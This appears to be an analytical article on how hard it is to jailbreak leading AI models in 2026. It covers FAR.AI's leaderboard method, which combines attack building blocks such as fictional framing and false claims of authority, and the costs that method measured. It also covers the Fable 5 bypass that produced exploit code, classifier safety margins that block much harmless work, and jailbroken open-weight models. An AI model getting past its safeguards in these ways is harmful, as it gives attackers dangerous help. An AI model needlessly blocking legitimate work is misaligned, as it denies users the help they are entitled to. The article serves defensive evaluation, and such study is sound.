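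Davies attributes the improvement to money and staff. In a competition that the institute ran with the company Gray Swan, models were much harder to break when the companies behind them had invested in classifiers and special training. More capable models were only slightly harder to break, although some researchers had expected capability alone to let models recognize the tricks.

Davies himself says that hours are a rough measure. Seven hours is about one working day for a team of specialists, which would not deter a well-funded group. But the team had become more skilled over those months, so a defence that took them seven hours to break at the end was stronger than one that would have taken them seven hours at the start. Davies expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences do, and thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it".

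### What a jailbreak costs

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues compare the cost of jailbreaking different companies' models. They work with FAR.AI, the non-profit behind some of the Go research, and in July 2026 they ran the same attacks against four leading models.

The researchers began with 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from published papers, code collections and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example inside a piece of fiction or an unfinished document. Another 21 add pressure, such as a false claim of authority, 17 change the form of the text, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced jailbreaker chose another 500.

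The researchers tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Testing every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they used three rounds. An attack first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of another 24. They tested the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

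| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

An attack counts in this table if it was universal in at least one domain. One person chose a set of attacks without tuning them to any particular model, and more than three-quarters of them were universal for Grok 4.5.

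The cost is the amount spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The researchers spent about $3,700 testing Grok and found 63, or $58 each. This calculation is impossible when no jailbreaks are found, so for the other two models they calculated a lower limit on the cost. If none of 1,000 randomly drawn attacks works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of all such attacks would. The researchers used a limit of this kind to calculate the $14,200 figure.

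They also calculated the cost for a thriftier attacker, who tries random attacks one at a time. This attacker tests each attack briefly, confirms the promising ones on about 100 requests and stops at the first success. In the domains where universal jailbreaks were found, the attacker would pay between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The amounts depend on the method, but the ranking of the models by cost stayed the same under every setting they tried.

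Biology was an exception to the bad results, as the random search found no universal jailbreak there for any of the four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, therefore wrongly suggests that $58 bought an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. Earlier in the summer, ten of the chosen attacks had worked universally in biology on Grok 4.3, but none of those ten did on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse. This fits Davies's view that robustness appears where a company works on it.

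### Why the leaderboard is a floor

An automated judge decided which answers were harmful. People checked 600 answers and found that it had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the true counts of successful attacks are probably higher. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

A larger limitation is that every attack was fixed in advance. The researchers left out adaptive methods, which query a model repeatedly and adjust to its replies, because they cost too much to run at this scale. One of the omitted methods was from a 2026 paper that Davies co-wrote. The researchers note that adaptive methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop succeeding. *The Attacker Moves Second* had found the same difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. The results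 are therefore least informative for the two models that scored zero.

The dollar figures also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Someone starting from nothing would need time and skill as well. The $14,200 figure covers only attacks drawn from that toolkit, and a different kind of attack might cost less to find, or far more.

FAR.AI designed its "minimal standard" with these limits in mind. A model that fails it lacks defences that competitors already use, but passing it doesn't rule out that the model may be insecure.

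### Fixable gaps and imperfect defences

FAR.AI says in its announcement that every weakness in the test belongs to a known class with a known defence, and that security today is "a choice, not a limit of technology". But in its June statement, Anthropic doubted that perfect resistance is possible yet.

The two claims don't conflict, because FAR.AI is talking about catching up with the best competitors and Anthropic about a standard that no competitor has reached. The evidence for FAR.AI's claim is good, since Anthropic and OpenAI use the recommended defences in their products and both passed. But Timm and colleagues point out that those defences took more than a year of repeated testing and repair. Another company that knows what to build may still need months to make it work.

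Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI and also worked on the Go attacks, was fairly pessimistic about defence until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. He has not concluded that the problem is solved. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that safeguards are not robust. They add that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

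Layers also have to keep working from one version to the next. The leaderboard's July figures predate Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. Before that release, SecureBio, an outside group that assesses biological risks, tested an early version with its biological classifiers switched off. That version rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening, although earlier OpenAI models had refused in the same situation (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). SecureBio told OpenAI, and the next version refused every request. Versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

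So the model on its own had largely stopped refusing on this task, and a customer would have noticed nothing because the outer layer still worked. That is a good reason to have several layers and to test each one alone. It is weaker evidence about determined attackers, since a high refusal rate on a set of test requests does not measure how long a jailbreak would take to find.

### Three weeks in June

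A dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, alongside the restricted Mythos 5. Within days, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots and said he had obtained useful material on hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) took the opposite view.

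The US government acted on a different report. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify flaws in software, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. On the afternoon of 12 June, the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

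Officials published little of their reasoning, and the order gave no details of the security concern, so most of what is known about the bypass comes from the company, which had an interest in playing it down. The government's position is still easy to defend, because only safeguards separated the public model from one that Anthropic itself describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly every human expert. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* notes that those safeguards were supposed to block this kind of use.

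Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It reported that three less capable models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The company called the jailbreak narrow rather than universal because it unlocked only one borderline behaviour. It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

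If the tests with weaker models are right, they are strong evidence that this bypass did little harm, but they do not show that the safeguards worked. Anthropic described the behaviour as routine defensive work, but it later listed writing exploits among the things Fable 5's classifiers should block. So by the usual definition, Amazon had found a jailbreak, though apparently a minor one.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to the company, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious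 activity and collaborate on future releases. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which the Center for AI Safety says reportedly reflected similar worries.

FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, so its leaderboard result applies to the model with the added classifier, not the version that Amazon's researchers had got past.

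### Grading a jailbreak

To avoid another such argument, Anthropic proposed a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, for a finding that is merely informative, to CJS-4, for a critical one, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Testers score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the results:

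- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- For how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker learn the technique?

The first question alone can decide the rating, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, but one that did so today would score zero because every scanner already detects the flaw.

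Assessors may raise the total but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow and unreliable technique revealed one very dangerous flaw, or if no quick repair was possible.

Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools makes sense for judging harm, and Anthropic had just made the same argument in its own defence. But as the weaker models on the market improve, the same safeguard failure scores lower, so a company's record could improve without any change to its defences. The draft doesn't measure how well a safeguard does what its developer claims, which was part of what worried the government.

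### The safety margin

Fable 5's safeguards were hard to beat partly because they also blocked a lot of harmless work. Anthropic leaves what it calls a safety margin by setting its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent. If the classifiers were set to block only harmful requests, a small error could let one through. With the margin, an attacker who shifts the classifier's judgement slightly may reach only harmless material.

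Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Its classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, and risky uses that professionals also need, such as breaking into a network to test it. They are meant to allow plainly harmless work, such as debugging. Low-risk work that mostly helps defenders falls between these, and the company admits to blocking "a large fraction" of it. It set a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and many users complained. The classifier it added in June blocked even more ordinary coding and debugging.

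Needless blocks pile up because attackers are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and it catches 99 of them. It also blocks 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999. The share of blocked requests that are really harmful is

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%.

About 99 of every 100 blocked requests are therefore harmless, even though the classifier is right 99% of the time. Catching the last harmful request would barely change this, but reducing false alarms would help much more. If the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.05% of harmless requests, it would block about 500 of them, and one in six blocked requests would be harmful.

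The same calculation shows why a single block is poor grounds for closing an account. A provider can learn more from patterns over time, and Anthropic began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to study jailbreaks. But false alarms tend to fall repeatedly on the same people, so a security engineer who asks about software flaws all day will keep looking suspicious.

A company can make false alarms less disruptive, as Anthropic does by passing blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. It can also narrow the margin once it has a better classifier or more confidence. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026, while still barring risky work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the classifier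 now triggers on far fewer harmless questions, though some margin remains. FAR.AI ran its tests three weeks earlier, so its clean result for biology applies to the stricter setting.

### Models that anyone can download

Almost all of this progress depends on the company running the model itself, and every model on the leaderboard was available to customers only through the company. Davies reports much less progress on models whose weights attackers can access, and *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* describes the safeguards on such models as brittle.

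In FAR.AI's own work, for example, Timm and colleagues needed hundreds of realistic harmful requests for their test and sample answers for the judge to compare against. They got both from a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with published weights. They also used models with published weights to rate the requests, because the commercial ones kept refusing.
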